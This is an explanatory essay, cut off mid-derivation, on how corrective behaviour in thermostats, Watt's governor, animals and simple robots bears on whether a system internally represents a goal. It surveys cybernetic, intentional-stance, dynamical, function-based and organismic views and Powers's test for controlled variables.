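# Inferring internal goals from self-correcting behaviour, and what neural evidence adds

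## Self-correcting systems and the question of an internal goal

A self-correcting system returns to a particular state after an outside influence pushes it away. A room thermostat is the familiar example, but bacteria, flies and some trained neural networks also fit this description. People readily say that such systems have goals, and philosophers disagree about how to interpret these statements. *Goal attributions in biology*, a philosophical paper on how biologists describe organisms, considers whether they are literally true, express an anthropomorphic bias, or serve as a useful heuristic. A narrower question is when corrective behaviour justifies the claim that something inside the system represents the state it returns to.

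### The loop in a thermostat

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the boiler on. The boiler warms the room, which changes the next measurement, and the thermostat switches it off when the room reaches 20 degrees. If somebody opens a window and the temperature drops, the boiler starts again. A boiler on a timer lacks this feedback loop, so it runs for an hour whatever the room's temperature.

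All of this is visible in an old mechanical thermostat. A two-metal strip bends as it warms, and the dial moves an electrical contact closer to the strip or further away. The strip's curvature represents the measured temperature, and the contact's position represents the target of 20 degrees. The thermostat compares the two temperatures by whether the strip touches the contact.

The temperature of the room is the *controlled variable*, the quantity the system keeps steady against disturbances. A *disturbance* is an outside influence, such as the open window, that would move the controlled variable if the system did nothing. The *target* is the state the corrections tend toward, as an observer describes it. Somebody who watched the boiler for a week could work out a target of about 20 degrees without opening the casing. The *set point* is the value at which the temperature settles, whether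 or not anything inside the system stores it. The position of the contact is a *stored target*, which engineers call a reference signal. A stored target is an internal state that fixes the set point, is compared with the measured value, and can change by itself. An *error signal* carries the difference between the stored target and the measured value, and *gain* is how strongly a system responds to a given error or input.

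A set point can exist without a stored target, so the two need separate terms. Some electric heating elements increase in resistance as they warm, so they draw more power in a cold room than in a warm one. A room with such an element settles at the temperature where the heat supplied equals the heat lost, and the element partly compensates for a cold draught. Nothing in this system stores a target temperature the way the contact behind a thermostat's dial does. A *balance point* is a set point that exists because opposing processes cancel there.

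Anyone with the wiring diagram of a machine that has a dial or a button can determine whether it stores a target. *The Things We Do*, a book on purposeful behaviour, gives the example of a car's cruise control. When the driver presses the "set" button, an electrical signal for the desired speed goes to a comparator, and the system varies its output until the signal for the actual speed very nearly matches. Nobody has such a diagram for a cat, so the classic attempt to define purpose for both machines and animals began from behaviour alone.

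### Purpose as feedback from the goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose in terms of self-correction. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft device that had to predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. He considers the essay central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

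"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" considers only an object's output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and the outside events that modify the object. It deliberately leaves out internal structure. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition of purposeful behaviour. A roulette wheel is designed not to meet it, and a clock does not meet it because its orderly movement tends toward no final condition.

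Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the error, or difference between the object's present state and the final state, governs what the object does. Teleology had lost credibility because it seemed to require a cause later in time than its effect. Their definition avoids that difficulty because the error exists in the present, and they held that teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism.

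Rosenblueth and colleagues also made the stronger claim that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, because "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time to direct the behavior". The qualifier "at some time" matters for cases such as a snake striking at a frog. The strike is too fast for the snake's eyes to correct it, so they class it as purposeful behaviour without feedback; the necessary signals presumably arrived before the strike began.

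Parts of the essay are hard to reconcile with its method, which sets aside the internal workings of a system. In one example, a patient with damage to the cerebellum tries to drink from a glass. The hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The final condition never comes about, yet the three men ascribe a purpose to the patient without hesitation. Elsewhere they call the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact". They also make a claim about the inside of the nervous system when they suggest that an experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex sets off the output pathways without setting off a purpose.

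The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the proposal seven years later in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He observed that if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, then a static object is behaving when other things move around it. He also complained that the original essay never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things are mutually related. This complaint has force, because a wind-up toy car that runs across the floor and stops against the wall supplies its own energy and ends in a definite spatial relation to another object. Only the feedback requirement excludes the toy, so the theory depends on what counts as feedback.

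Taylor's criticisms are less useful here than a remark he made in passing. He suggested that negative feedback could equally be described as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. He took this to be equivalent to the 1943 wording, but it includes no goal, error or comparison. The heating element with the rising resistance easily satisfies Taylor's wording. Whether it also satisfies the 1943 wording depends on whether anything about it counts as a "margin of error", which its behaviour does not settle.

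In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some irritation that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the original essay. One lasting point from their reply, reported by Tugby (2024) in *The property of goal-directedness*, is that a weapon could come to pursue innocent victims against its designer's intentions. The builder's wishes do not decide what a machine steers toward, which is a fact about the machine itself.

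### The cat at an empty mousehole

A more damaging objection is what philosophers call the problem of the missing goal object, in which the thing sought does not exist. Israel Scheffler, a philosopher who wrote on teleology from the late 1950s, imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the hole is empty, there is no mouse to give off a sound or smell, so no signal from the goal can be guiding the cat, yet most people would say that the cat is waiting for a mouse.

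The case raises a further problem, which Tugby reports that Scheffler called the "difficulty of multiple goals". An animal's crouching fits waiting for a mouse and waiting for a bird equally well. Success can identify the goal, but if the animal fails, an indefinite number of hypotheses fit what the observer has seen. Even success does not always settle the question, because a single action has many outcomes. Michael and Christensen (2016), in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading*, point out that someone reaching for a tap probably aims to start the water if the tap is off, and to stop it or adjust the flow if the tap is running.

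Both difficulties arise for a thermostat. If one is set to 20 degrees in midwinter, in a room with a missing window pane, the boiler may run day and night while the room stays at 14. An observer who sees only the boiler and the room cannot tell whether the thermostat is set to 20 or 25, or whether the boiler's switch is jammed. The thermostat also receives no signal from its goal, because a room at 20 degrees does not exist. Its sensor is in air at 14 degrees, and the 20 used in the comparison comes from the contact behind the dial.

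The phrase "signals from the goal" seems natural in the torpedo example because a ship does give off noise, but the same noise could guide a vessel built to keep away from ships. The ship is a target rather than a hazard because of how the torpedo's internal mechanism steers in response to the sound.

So the goal, or whatever determines it, must be inside the system. This does not establish that the cat has an internal representation of a mouse, because at least two accounts of the cat do not require one.

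One repair appeals to what the cat would do. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it and kept adjusting to its movements. Similarly, if somebody mended the window, the room would level off at 20, while the jammed boiler would go on heating past it. Tugby finds that the obvious versions of this repair either face counterexamples or become empty. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of a system that no list of such conditionals can replace. Even if the repair worked, it would require only that the cat be ready to pounce on small moving things, and that readiness need not include anything that represents a mouse.

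The other account relies on the history of an action. Michael and Christensen discuss a definition by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly, on which an outcome is the goal of an action if actions of that type have produced it in the past and the present action occurs partly for that reason. Crouching at holes has led to catching mice before, and the cat crouches now partly because of this. Catching a mouse is therefore its goal even when the hole is empty, and the definition doesn't refer to any mental state.

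The case of the missing mouse therefore shows that behaviour need not be steered by a goal object that is present, but it doesn't show what does steer it. William Powers, who developed a theory of behaviour as control, reviewed this literature in 1978 and judged that none of the arguments had settled the issue of inner purposes. He said that all of them, including his own, were qualitative.

### External goals and internal goals

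Some of the confusion comes from the word "goal". *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) separates two senses of it with the example of a person who faces a closed box and wants it open. The external goal is the open box, a state of the environment that does not yet exist. The internal goal is something in the person that guides their behaviour, such as a mental representation of the open box.

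Behaviour can be directed at an external goal without any internal representation directing it. A plant turns toward light, and a swinging pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point. An observer who knows the present circumstances and the end state can often predict what such a system will do without assuming anything about its internal workings. The same is usually true of a thermostat, since the room temperature and the target of 20 degrees are enough to predict when the boiler will fire.

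An account of a system's internal states becomes useful when the real conditions and the target aren't enough to predict its behaviour. If someone holds a warm lamp beside a boiler's temperature sensor, the boiler stays off even in a freezing room. Someone who knows only the real temperature and the target will wrongly expect it to turn on. To predict correctly, they need to know that the boiler responds to an internal measurement. Psychologists use a similar method to test whether children understand beliefs, by asking them what a misinformed person will do.

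A lamp placed near a thermostat can make it misread the room's temperature. This reveals the thermostat's internal measurement but gives no evidence about an internal goal. Goals cannot be exposed in the same way, because a goal cannot be mistaken as a reading can. If a sleeve catches the dial and moves it to 31 degrees, the thermostat corrects toward 31, even if the household wanted 21. Evidence for an internal goal therefore has to come from something other than the system's mistakes about the world.

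### Five claims that are easy to run together

"It has a goal" can mean any of the following, and each asserts more than the one before.

1. **The system returns to a state.** Take a room with a 1,500-watt heater, no thermostat, and a loss of 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the outdoor air. It settles 15 degrees above the outdoor temperature, and returns there after somebody opens the door for a minute.

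2. **The system controls a variable.** That room does not. If the night turns 10 degrees colder, the room ends up 10 degrees colder as well, because the heater does nothing about it. With a thermostat and a big enough boiler, the room stays near 20 and the boiler burns more fuel. To establish control, an investigator compares how far the variable moved with how far the disturbance alone would have moved it, which takes some algebra.

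3. **A stored target sets the value.** The heating element with the climbing resistance acts against a draught and has no stored target, so control is not enough. The direct evidence is an *intervention*: change the internal state that supposedly stores the target, leave the rest alone, and see whether the set point moves as predicted.

4. **That state represents the target.** A *goal representation* is an internal state that stands for a target, guides action toward it, and can be present when the target is absent or unreachable. The contact behind the dial keeps its position in the room with the missing pane, which counts in its favour. Whether the contact stands for 20 degrees, or merely causes the boiler to stop there, depends on the definition of representation, and philosophers hold rival ones. A goal representation also differs from a *model of the environment*, meaning internal states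 that track or predict how the surroundings behave. A cat that runs to where a mouse is about to be must predict the mouse's path, but a mouse that predicts the cat's path is trying to get away.

5. **The system has primitive cognition.** This is the simplest processing that a given account counts as cognitive rather than merely physiological or mechanical. Accounts draw the line in different places, and somebody could grant that the contact represents 20 degrees and still deny that a thermostat has any cognition.

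The claims are ordered by how much they assert, but they do not form a strict chain of entailment. For example, the patient with the shaking hand has a goal but cannot bring the glass to the state that would satisfy it.

To call a system sentient, meaning that it can have experiences such as pain or pleasure, is a further claim. A thermostat returns the room to a temperature, controls that temperature and has a stored target, but none of this is a reason to think that a cold room feels unpleasant to it.

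## What would count as representing a goal

Philosophers disagree about what it would take for the contact behind a thermostat's dial to represent 20 degrees. On one view, a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. On another, the physical interaction between a system and its surroundings fully explains the correction, so positing an inner representation would add nothing. Function-based theories require an internal state that has a particular content, affects behaviour because of that content, and can be wrong. An organismic view ties goals to how a living thing maintains itself.

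Philosophers have argued about much of this using the example of the governor that James Watt added to the steam engine in the 1780s. They agree about how it works, so they disagree about what it represents mostly because they have different standards for what counts as representation.

### How the governor holds a speed

A steam engine turns a heavy flywheel, whose speed drifts when the fire burns hotter or the workload changes. Watt kept the speed steady with a device that millers already used in windmills. Bechtel's 1998 article *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* describes how it works. The flywheel drives an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, so less steam reaches the engine and the flywheel slows. When the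 flywheel turns too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

Lecture notes from Mustansiriyah University derive the height at which the balls hang. Suppose a ball of mass m circles at distance r from the spindle, with angular speed ω, at a vertical distance h below the pivot. Rotation tends to lift the ball with a turning effect of mω²r × h, and its weight pulls it back with a turning effect of mg × r. The two cancel when

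h = g/ω²

The mass and the distance from the spindle have dropped out. At 60 revolutions per minute the balls hang about 25 centimetres below the pivot, and at 70 about 18, whatever they weigh. (The derivation ignores the weight of the arms and the linkage.)

The governor does not hold the speed perfectly. At a given governor setting, the engine runs slower under a heavier load, according to *Of Engines, Governors and Nomenclature*, a letter in Farm Collector. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. The arms hold it further open only when they hang lower, which requires the spindle to turn more slowly.

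### Goals as useful descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's exact state. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. A person playing a chess program takes this stance when she expects it to protect its queen, even if she knows nothing about its code. For Dennett, if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and goals, with no further requirement on its internal workings.

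This approach may seem to let us attribute minds to anything. Dennett's best answer is a story about Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They could predict each finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but they would miss that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements and had the same effect on the market. Describing what he wants captures a real pattern that the particle-by-particle prediction leaves out. The approach also deals easily with the cat at the empty mousehole. An observer who supposes that the cat wants a mouse and thinks one may come out will predict its behaviour well whether or not there is a mouse.

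The intentional stance roughly predicts the governor's behaviour but gets some details wrong. If the governor "wants" 60 revolutions per minute and "believes" that the engine is doing 55, it should open the valve, and it does. But an agent that wanted 60 and could still open the valve further would keep opening it, whereas the governor under a heavy load settles below 60. If the arms act on the valve too strongly, the speed swings up and down without settling, which the intentional stance also fails to predict. A description of the linkage predicts both effects. Dennett was nonetheless willing to speak of a thermostat's beliefs, and regarded the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree. As a designer adds more sensors and more ways of heating the house, fewer interpretations of the thermostat's states remain plausible.

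The strategy also works on a system's parts. Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, recalls Dennett's example of an electronic calculator. To understand the circuit, it helps to say that one component subtracts, another carries the one, and a third remembers an earlier result. At a small enough scale, such descriptions stop being useful and only the physical description is left. So Dennett's reason for looking inside the machine is to find a better way of predicting it.

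*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) discusses a theory on which living things infer the causes of what they sense. It grants that even a Watt governor can be described as making inferences, but says that the governor is best thought of as *being* a model of its environment, from an outside observer's point of view, and not as *having* one. The theorem that Virgo and colleagues published in 2025 also concerns what an observer can read into a regulator. Saying that a system has a model is justified if that hypothesis yields new predictions. This test is stricter than Dennett's, and the governor fails it because its equations of motion already give all the predictions.

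### The case against inner stand-ins

In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), the philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued that Watt's governor represents nothing and that minds may resemble it more than they resemble digital computers. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the pressure change needed and the matching valve adjustment, make the adjustment, and start again. This machine would need internal symbols for the actual and desired speeds. Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps.

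Van Gelder did not rely on an unusual definition. He took a representation to be a state that stands in for some further state of affairs and so enables the system to behave appropriately toward it. The obvious candidate is the angle of the arms, which might stand in for the speed of the engine. He gave four reasons for rejecting it, which Bechtel sets out:

- Standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and mentioning them would explain nothing more.
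- Even if the angle correlated with the speed, correlation is not enough for representation.
- The angle does not properly correlate with the speed, because except at equilibrium the arms lag behind the engine.
- The angle and the speed determine each other all the time, and "standing for" is too simple a notion for that relationship.

The mathematics makes the last two reasons clearer. If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, l the length of the arm, ω the speed of the spindle and c a constant for friction, the arm moves according to

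d²θ/dt² = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − c dθ/dt

The terms on the right are the lifting effect of rotation, the pull of gravity, and friction. If the arm is at rest relative to the spindle, the equation reduces to l cos θ = g/ω², which is the height formula again. While the speed is changing, the equation gives only the arm's acceleration, so the arm's position also depends on where it was and how fast it was already moving. A second equation makes the engine's speed depend on the valve, and therefore on θ. Predicting either quantity for more than a moment requires solving both equations together. Neither equation contains a term for the desired speed.

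Van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, extended the idea into the general hypothesis that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, which he presented as an open empirical question. Some of the best support came from engineering. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots from layers of simple controllers, without a central model of the room. One layer steered away from obstacles, another made the robot wander, and another sent it toward distant places. The robots coped with cluttered laboratories, which showed that at least some competent behaviour does not need such a model.

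Randall Beer, who studies simulated creatures with very small nervous systems, applied the approach to a task closer to cognition. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents that had to open their mouths for edible food and keep them shut for inedible food. Two smells predicted the two kinds of food, but the pairing switched unpredictably during an agent's life. The simplest agents that succeeded had three neurons. The researchers used equations for the joint activity of those neurons to explain how the agents changed their responses after a mistake. They could also describe the network as a machine that moved between a few discrete states, depending on which smell currently went with edible food.

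This second description makes Beer's agents a weaker example for van Gelder. In later work by Beer and Williams (2015), an agent watched one falling object and then had to catch or avoid another, depending on which was larger. The agent must therefore have kept some trace of the first object's size. Watt's governor needs no such trace, because the spindle connects it to the engine the whole time. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, whom Bechtel cites, call tasks such as long-range planning "representation-hungry" because they depend on things that are not present. Goals often concern absent things too.

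Opponents of representation differ in how much they claim. Raleigh distinguishes the weaker claim that psychological explanations need not mention inner representations from the stronger claim that ascribing representational content to parts of a brain is a confusion. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend the stronger claim for basic forms of cognition, though they accept that language users have thoughts that can be true or false. They argue that a structural match between a neural state and the world explains how the state guides behaviour, so its supposed content plays no causal role.

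Raleigh finds this unpersuasive. People make true and useful causal claims in chemistry, biology and economics, even though physics can seem to leave the properties they cite with no causal role, and Hutto and Myin do not think physics is the only legitimate level of explanation. He recommends the weaker claim, which leaves the question to be settled case by case. This seems right, since the success of a governor or a robot without a map shows only that those machines can work without representations.

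### Content, use and error

Function-based theories try to say what makes an internal state a representation. Bechtel summarises two versions, by the philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan. Dretske starts from information, which he explains as reliable covariation. The height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about temperature because temperature changes the height. Smoke carries information about fire in the same way, but it does not represent or misrepresent fire. To be a representation, a state must also have the *function* of carrying the information. It acquires this function through selection, if another part of the system uses the state because of the information it carries.

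Adding a function allows for *misrepresentation*, in which a state occurs without carrying the information it is supposed to carry. Millikan goes further and argues that a state can represent something without ever having covaried with it. Fertilising eggs is the function of sperm, even though most sperm never do so. Similarly, a radiation alarm in a building that never has a leak may give only false alarms, but each one still represents a leak.

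Bechtel uses these ideas to answer van Gelder. In his account, a representation involves the thing represented, the state that carries information about it, and a user that relies on that information. In the governor, these are the speed of the flywheel, the angle of the arms, and the valve mechanism. The flywheel's speed cannot open a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form the valve could use. Anyone who explains the governor to a beginner will point this out, with or without the word "representation". Van Gelder himself explains that the arms rise as the speed increases, which closes the valve.

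Bechtel has answers to the remaining objections. He agrees that correlation is not enough for representation, but the valve also uses the angle, which he takes to meet the further requirement. He treats the lag as partial misrepresentation, which any theory of representation has to allow. He sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something that it also affects. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) also rejects van Gelder's conclusion and argues that the governor does compute.

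*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist this reading of the governor mainly because all its parts interact by force. That may well be why they resist it, but it is not a good reason, since nerve cells also influence each other by ordinary physical means.

A breakdown shows what the functional account adds. Suppose rust jams the governor's arms at the height for 60 revolutions per minute, and then the load comes off and the engine speeds up to 90. The equations of motion, with a very large friction term, describe this accurately, but nothing in them counts as a mistake. On the functional account, the arms misrepresent the speed, so the valve lets in too much steam. An engineer who wants to know what to repair needs the functional account.

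Some philosophers think that this is still too easy, because the governor cannot detect that its arms have jammed. Mark Bickhard requires that a system be able to detect its own errors, at least by registering that an action has not had the expected result. Jerry Fodor drew a similar contrast between Macbeth, who can find out that there is no dagger in front of him, and a frog, which cannot tell flies from pellets. Bielecka and Miłkowski build on this tradition in *Representationalism and Rationality* with the example of Alice, a student who waits for a bus that was cancelled the day before. Waiting will not get her to the university, but she is not irrational. The best explanation is that she misrepresents her situation. The same explanation applies to a dog that digs for a bone its owner has removed.

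Bielecka and Miłkowski then argue that creatures that learn from their mistakes must have internal physical states that carry such contents, because the creatures succeed more often as those states become more accurate. They cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) for the idea that accuracy causally influences success. They do not extend the argument to every kind of correction, and allow that simple tracking, such as a cell's movement along a chemical gradient, may not need representation.

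Their argument supports less about goals than it might seem to. It assumes that Alice wants to get to the university and infers that she has a false belief about the bus, just as the lamp beside the thermostat's sensor exposed the thermostat's reading and not its target. It doesn't show that she *represents* getting to the university rather than simply being disposed to go there.

A goal can go unfulfilled, but it cannot be mistaken in the way a reading can. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective's record is wrong. But if the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he did, not in the list. A representation of a goal is like the shopping list, so the function-based standard has to require that a state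 can go unfulfilled and that the system uses it to bring about what it specifies.

### Where the target speed is

Bechtel argues that the arms of Watt's governor represent the engine's current speed. Even if he is right, something else would have to represent the speed at which the engine is supposed to run. The imaginary computational governor stores that target speed so that it can compare the actual speed with it. In Watt's governor, the angle of the arms acts directly on the valve through the linkage, without any comparison.

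One might reply that the comparison is hidden in the linkage. Suppose that, near its working speed, a governor holds the valve 50 per cent open at 60 revolutions per minute and closes it by 5 percentage points for each extra revolution per minute. If n is the speed once the arms have settled, then

valve opening = 50 − 5(n − 60)

This looks like a target of 60 with an error of n − 60. But the same linkage also obeys

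valve opening = 75 − 5(n − 55)

and both formulas simplify to 350 − 5n. Somebody could rewrite the expression around any speed at all, so the 60 is a choice made by whoever writes the formula. The engine doesn't settle the matter either. It runs at 60 if the load requires a half-open valve, and at 55 if the load requires the valve to be three-quarters open.

The governor's target, if it has one, lies in its fixed geometry, meaning the lengths of the arms and rods and how they connect to the valve. Van Gelder might accept this as a representation of sorts, since he and Robert Port allow, in a passage that Bechtel quotes, that the parameter settings of a dynamical system can have "a representational status". Watt presumably chose the lengths to give a suitable speed, so they have a function. But having a function is not the same as representing something. The heart's function is to pump blood,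 but it does not represent blood being pumped. No part of the governor uses the length of a rod as information about the desired speed, and the length stays the same unless someone rebuilds the governor.

*Steam-engine governor*, a patent listed on Google Patents, describes a governor in which a spring holds back the rotating weights. The operator turns a nut to adjust the spring's tension so that it balances the weights at the desired speed. There is a good case that the tension is a stored target, because it can change while everything else stays the same, it sets the speed for a given load, and it opposes the force from the weights much as a thermostat's contact meets the bending strip. The spring also keeps its tension when the engine is standing still, and when the load is too heavy, the engine runs slower than the speed the operator chose. By the function-based standard, the tension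 is a plausible, though very simple, representation of a target speed. Some stricter standards require separate states resembling beliefs and desires.

If nobody turned the nut, an observer who saw only the engine's speed might be unable to tell this governor from one with a fixed linkage, because both would correct for changes in load and a designer could match their corrections as closely as he liked. To tell them apart, somebody would have to turn the nut or open the casing.

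### Goals that depend on staying alive

The spring's tension has a function because an engineer gave it one, and the engine's speed matters to the mill owner but not to the governor. Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that a system has genuine goals only if success and failure make a difference to it. They start from the idea that a living thing continually produces and repairs the parts that keep it alive. The heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body relies on it, and the heart relies on the rest of the body in turn. On this view, norms come from how the organism works now, whereas most function-based theories appeal to its evolutionary history.

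Barandiaran and Rama extend this from bodies to behaviour. An animal's habits support each other and form an organisation that can thrive or fall apart. They see goals as constraints on this organisation and describe them as *attractors*, a term from dynamics for states or patterns toward which a system tends from a range of starting points. A ball that rolls into a valley is moving toward an attractor. On their view, a goal need not be explicitly encoded anywhere.

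They do not think that attractors are enough. If a goal were simply the state in which a system ends up, no system could ever fail, because whatever state it reached would count as its goal. The ultimate goal of every living agent would be to die. They therefore use attractors that dissolve once the agent has satisfied them, and they add conditions that cover the whole course of an action:

- **Initiation.** The goal must shape the behaviour from its beginning. Somebody who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking there in order to find it, but bends down in order to pick it up.
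- **Modulation.** The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances and, if something blocks its way, to use another method.
- **Termination.** Success must lead on to something else. Failure must also have consequences, such as a better-aimed attempt, a new method, or a move to a different goal that serves the same larger purpose. A broken washing machine that runs the same programme again and again does not qualify.

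This account can answer the problem of the missing goal object. Barandiaran and Rama mention a bird that migrates toward a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. The place can still organise the bird's flight even though the bird can no longer breed there.

By this standard the governor has no goal of its own. It compensates for disturbances, but it has no other method to try and no further activity to move on to. It maintains no organisation that would be affected if the engine ran too fast all afternoon. A governor with an adjustable spring does no better. Neither does a robot that halts when its task is complete, since it may only have followed instructions to a point that an observer regards as success.

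Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to a mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds of this, the adult hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama describe this as a failure of coordination among looking, reaching and posture, in which a well-practised reach prevails, rather than as a misrepresentation of where the toy is. They report that infants do not reliably make the mistake when they only have to look, and that they do significantly better if they search standing up. These results are hard to explain if the infant simply has a false belief about the toy, since standing up should not correct it. They are easier to explain if a weak memory of the toy's location competes with a habit, so they do not rule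 out representation.

The organismic account's strength is that it explains whose goal a goal is, but it requires self-maintenance from the start, which is a weakness for anyone interested in machines. A robot could adapt its methods, abandon hopeless tasks and return to them later, and still not count as having goals because its activity does not sustain it. Much of the disagreement is about whether this exclusion is an insight or a stipulation. The account is also more about *having* goals than *representing* them. Barandiaran and Rama say that the way an action anticipates its own possible outcomes could be described as a disposition, as a representation of future states, or in the enactivist vocabulary they favour.

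### What evidence each standard needs

Looking inside a governor means opening its casing, while looking inside an animal means recording from its nervous system or intervening in it. How much this neural evidence can show depends on the standard for representation, and it matters most under the function-based standard. Bechtel's example is the work of Lettvin and colleagues (1959) on cells in the frog's retina that fire more when a small dark shape moves across their receptive field. The recordings showed what the cells' activity covaries with, but the frog's insect-catching behaviour was needed to justify calling them bug detectors.

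| Standard | Evidence it demands | Verdict on Watt's governor | Could neural evidence change its verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation (Dennett) | Attributing a goal predicts behaviour reliably across many situations | A goal in a very thin sense, since a description of the linkage predicts more | Only indirectly, by leading to better predictions or revealing behaviour that the attribution gets wrong |
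| Anti-representational (van Gelder, Brooks, Beer) | A model of the interaction between system and surroundings that explains the correction without a stand-in | It represents neither the current speed nor the target speed | Yes on the weaker claim, if an internal state explains something that the interaction leaves unexplained; no on Hutto and Myin's stronger claim about basic cognition |
| Function-based (Dretske, Millikan, Shea) | An internal state with a content, a part of the system that uses it for that content, and the possibility of error or non-fulfilment | The arms represent the current speed; nothing represents the target speed unless a separate adjustable part sets it | Yes, especially if changing the state alone changes what the system steers toward |
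| Organismic (Barandiaran and Rama) | A self-maintaining system whose actions begin, adapt and end in relation to a goal, with consequences if they fail | It has no goal of its own | In part: it can show how an animal's habits depend on each other, but it cannot make up for a lack of self-maintenance |

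## Testing whether a system controls a variable

A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back there after a push, and a heated room returns to 20 degrees after somebody closes the window, but only the room controls a variable, its temperature. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to find out what opposes the disturbance and how.

### Passive return

*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) describes a control system as one that uses a source of energy to actively keep a variable at its reference value. A boiler does this by burning extra gas when the room loses heat. A ball in a bowl also returns after someone pushes it up the side, but the push supplies the energy for its return. The definition also excludes a nail, which can hold a plank still against any ordinary push and which Kennaway treats as a stiffer version of the bowl. A variable may therefore hardly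 move even though no system is controlling it.

Two older criteria concern the pattern of behaviour rather than its energy supply. They come from the work of the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel on goal-directed systems from the 1950s onward. *Persistence* means that a system keeps heading for the same end when something knocks it off course. *Plasticity* means that it can reach that end from different starting points or by different routes. A dog chasing a rabbit shows persistence if it resumes the chase after a stumble, and plasticity if it runs round a fence it cannot jump.

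The ball meets the first criterion and half of the second, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the sides. But its only method is to roll downhill, and if a pebble stops it, it stays there. Excluding the ball because it has only one method is awkward, since the same test would exclude a thermostat with one boiler.

Nagel later added a requirement, adapted from Sommerhoff, that the disturbed quantity and the compensating quantity be independent except for the way the system connects them. In the bowl, the ball's position determines the force that returns it, and nobody can separate the two without changing the bowl. But a boiler can be on or off at any room temperature once somebody cuts the wire from the sensor. This suggests testing whether a system controls a variable by interrupting the connection, which should stop the control.

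### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers built such an interruption into a general test. One demonstration in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) used four cursors side by side on a screen, each free to move up and down. A computer pushed each cursor with a separate, slowly varying random disturbance. A single handle moved all four by equal amounts, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked people to pick one cursor and hold it steady.

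Watching the person's hand does not reveal the choice, because every movement of the handle affects every cursor. An investigator can find it as follows:

1. Guess the controlled variable, for example the height of the second cursor.
2. Disturb it, gently enough for the system to cope. In Kennaway's simulations, the telltale pattern broke down when disturbances varied ten times faster than the system could respond.
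3. Calculate how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
4. Compare this with how far it actually moves. If the two are about equal, the guess is wrong.
5. If it moves much less than expected, find what is opposing the disturbance and trace it to the system's own action.
6. Block the system's sensing of the variable. If the system was controlling it, the variable should now drift.
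7. If the guess fails, revise it and start again.

For the third step, Powers had to account for the handle's effect on the cursors. He calculated how much each cursor would wander if the handle and the disturbance moved it independently of each other. Over ten-minute runs, the three neglected cursors wandered about that much, while the chosen one wandered far less. When he covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

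The sixth step also deals with the ball, which rolls back to the bottom of the bowl whether or not anything can see it.

Revising the guess can mean looking for a less obvious variable. In another experiment, Powers asked people to keep constant some aspect of the display other than the position of a single cursor. Most were baffled at first, but then found that they could, for instance, keep the first and fourth cursors level with each other while both moved up and down. An investigator who tested each cursor's height would conclude that the person was controlling nothing, when they were controlling the difference between the two heights. Powers counted 16 features of the display that a person could hold constant with the one handle, though only one at a time.

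### The arithmetic of opposition

Suppose a person tries to hold a cursor 20 millimetres above the centre of the screen. Let y be its height, r the height the person is aiming for, o the handle's contribution to the height and d the disturbance's contribution. The cursor's height is the sum of the two contributions:

y = o + d

Assume that the handle's contribution is proportional to the error, with gain k:

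o = k(r − y)

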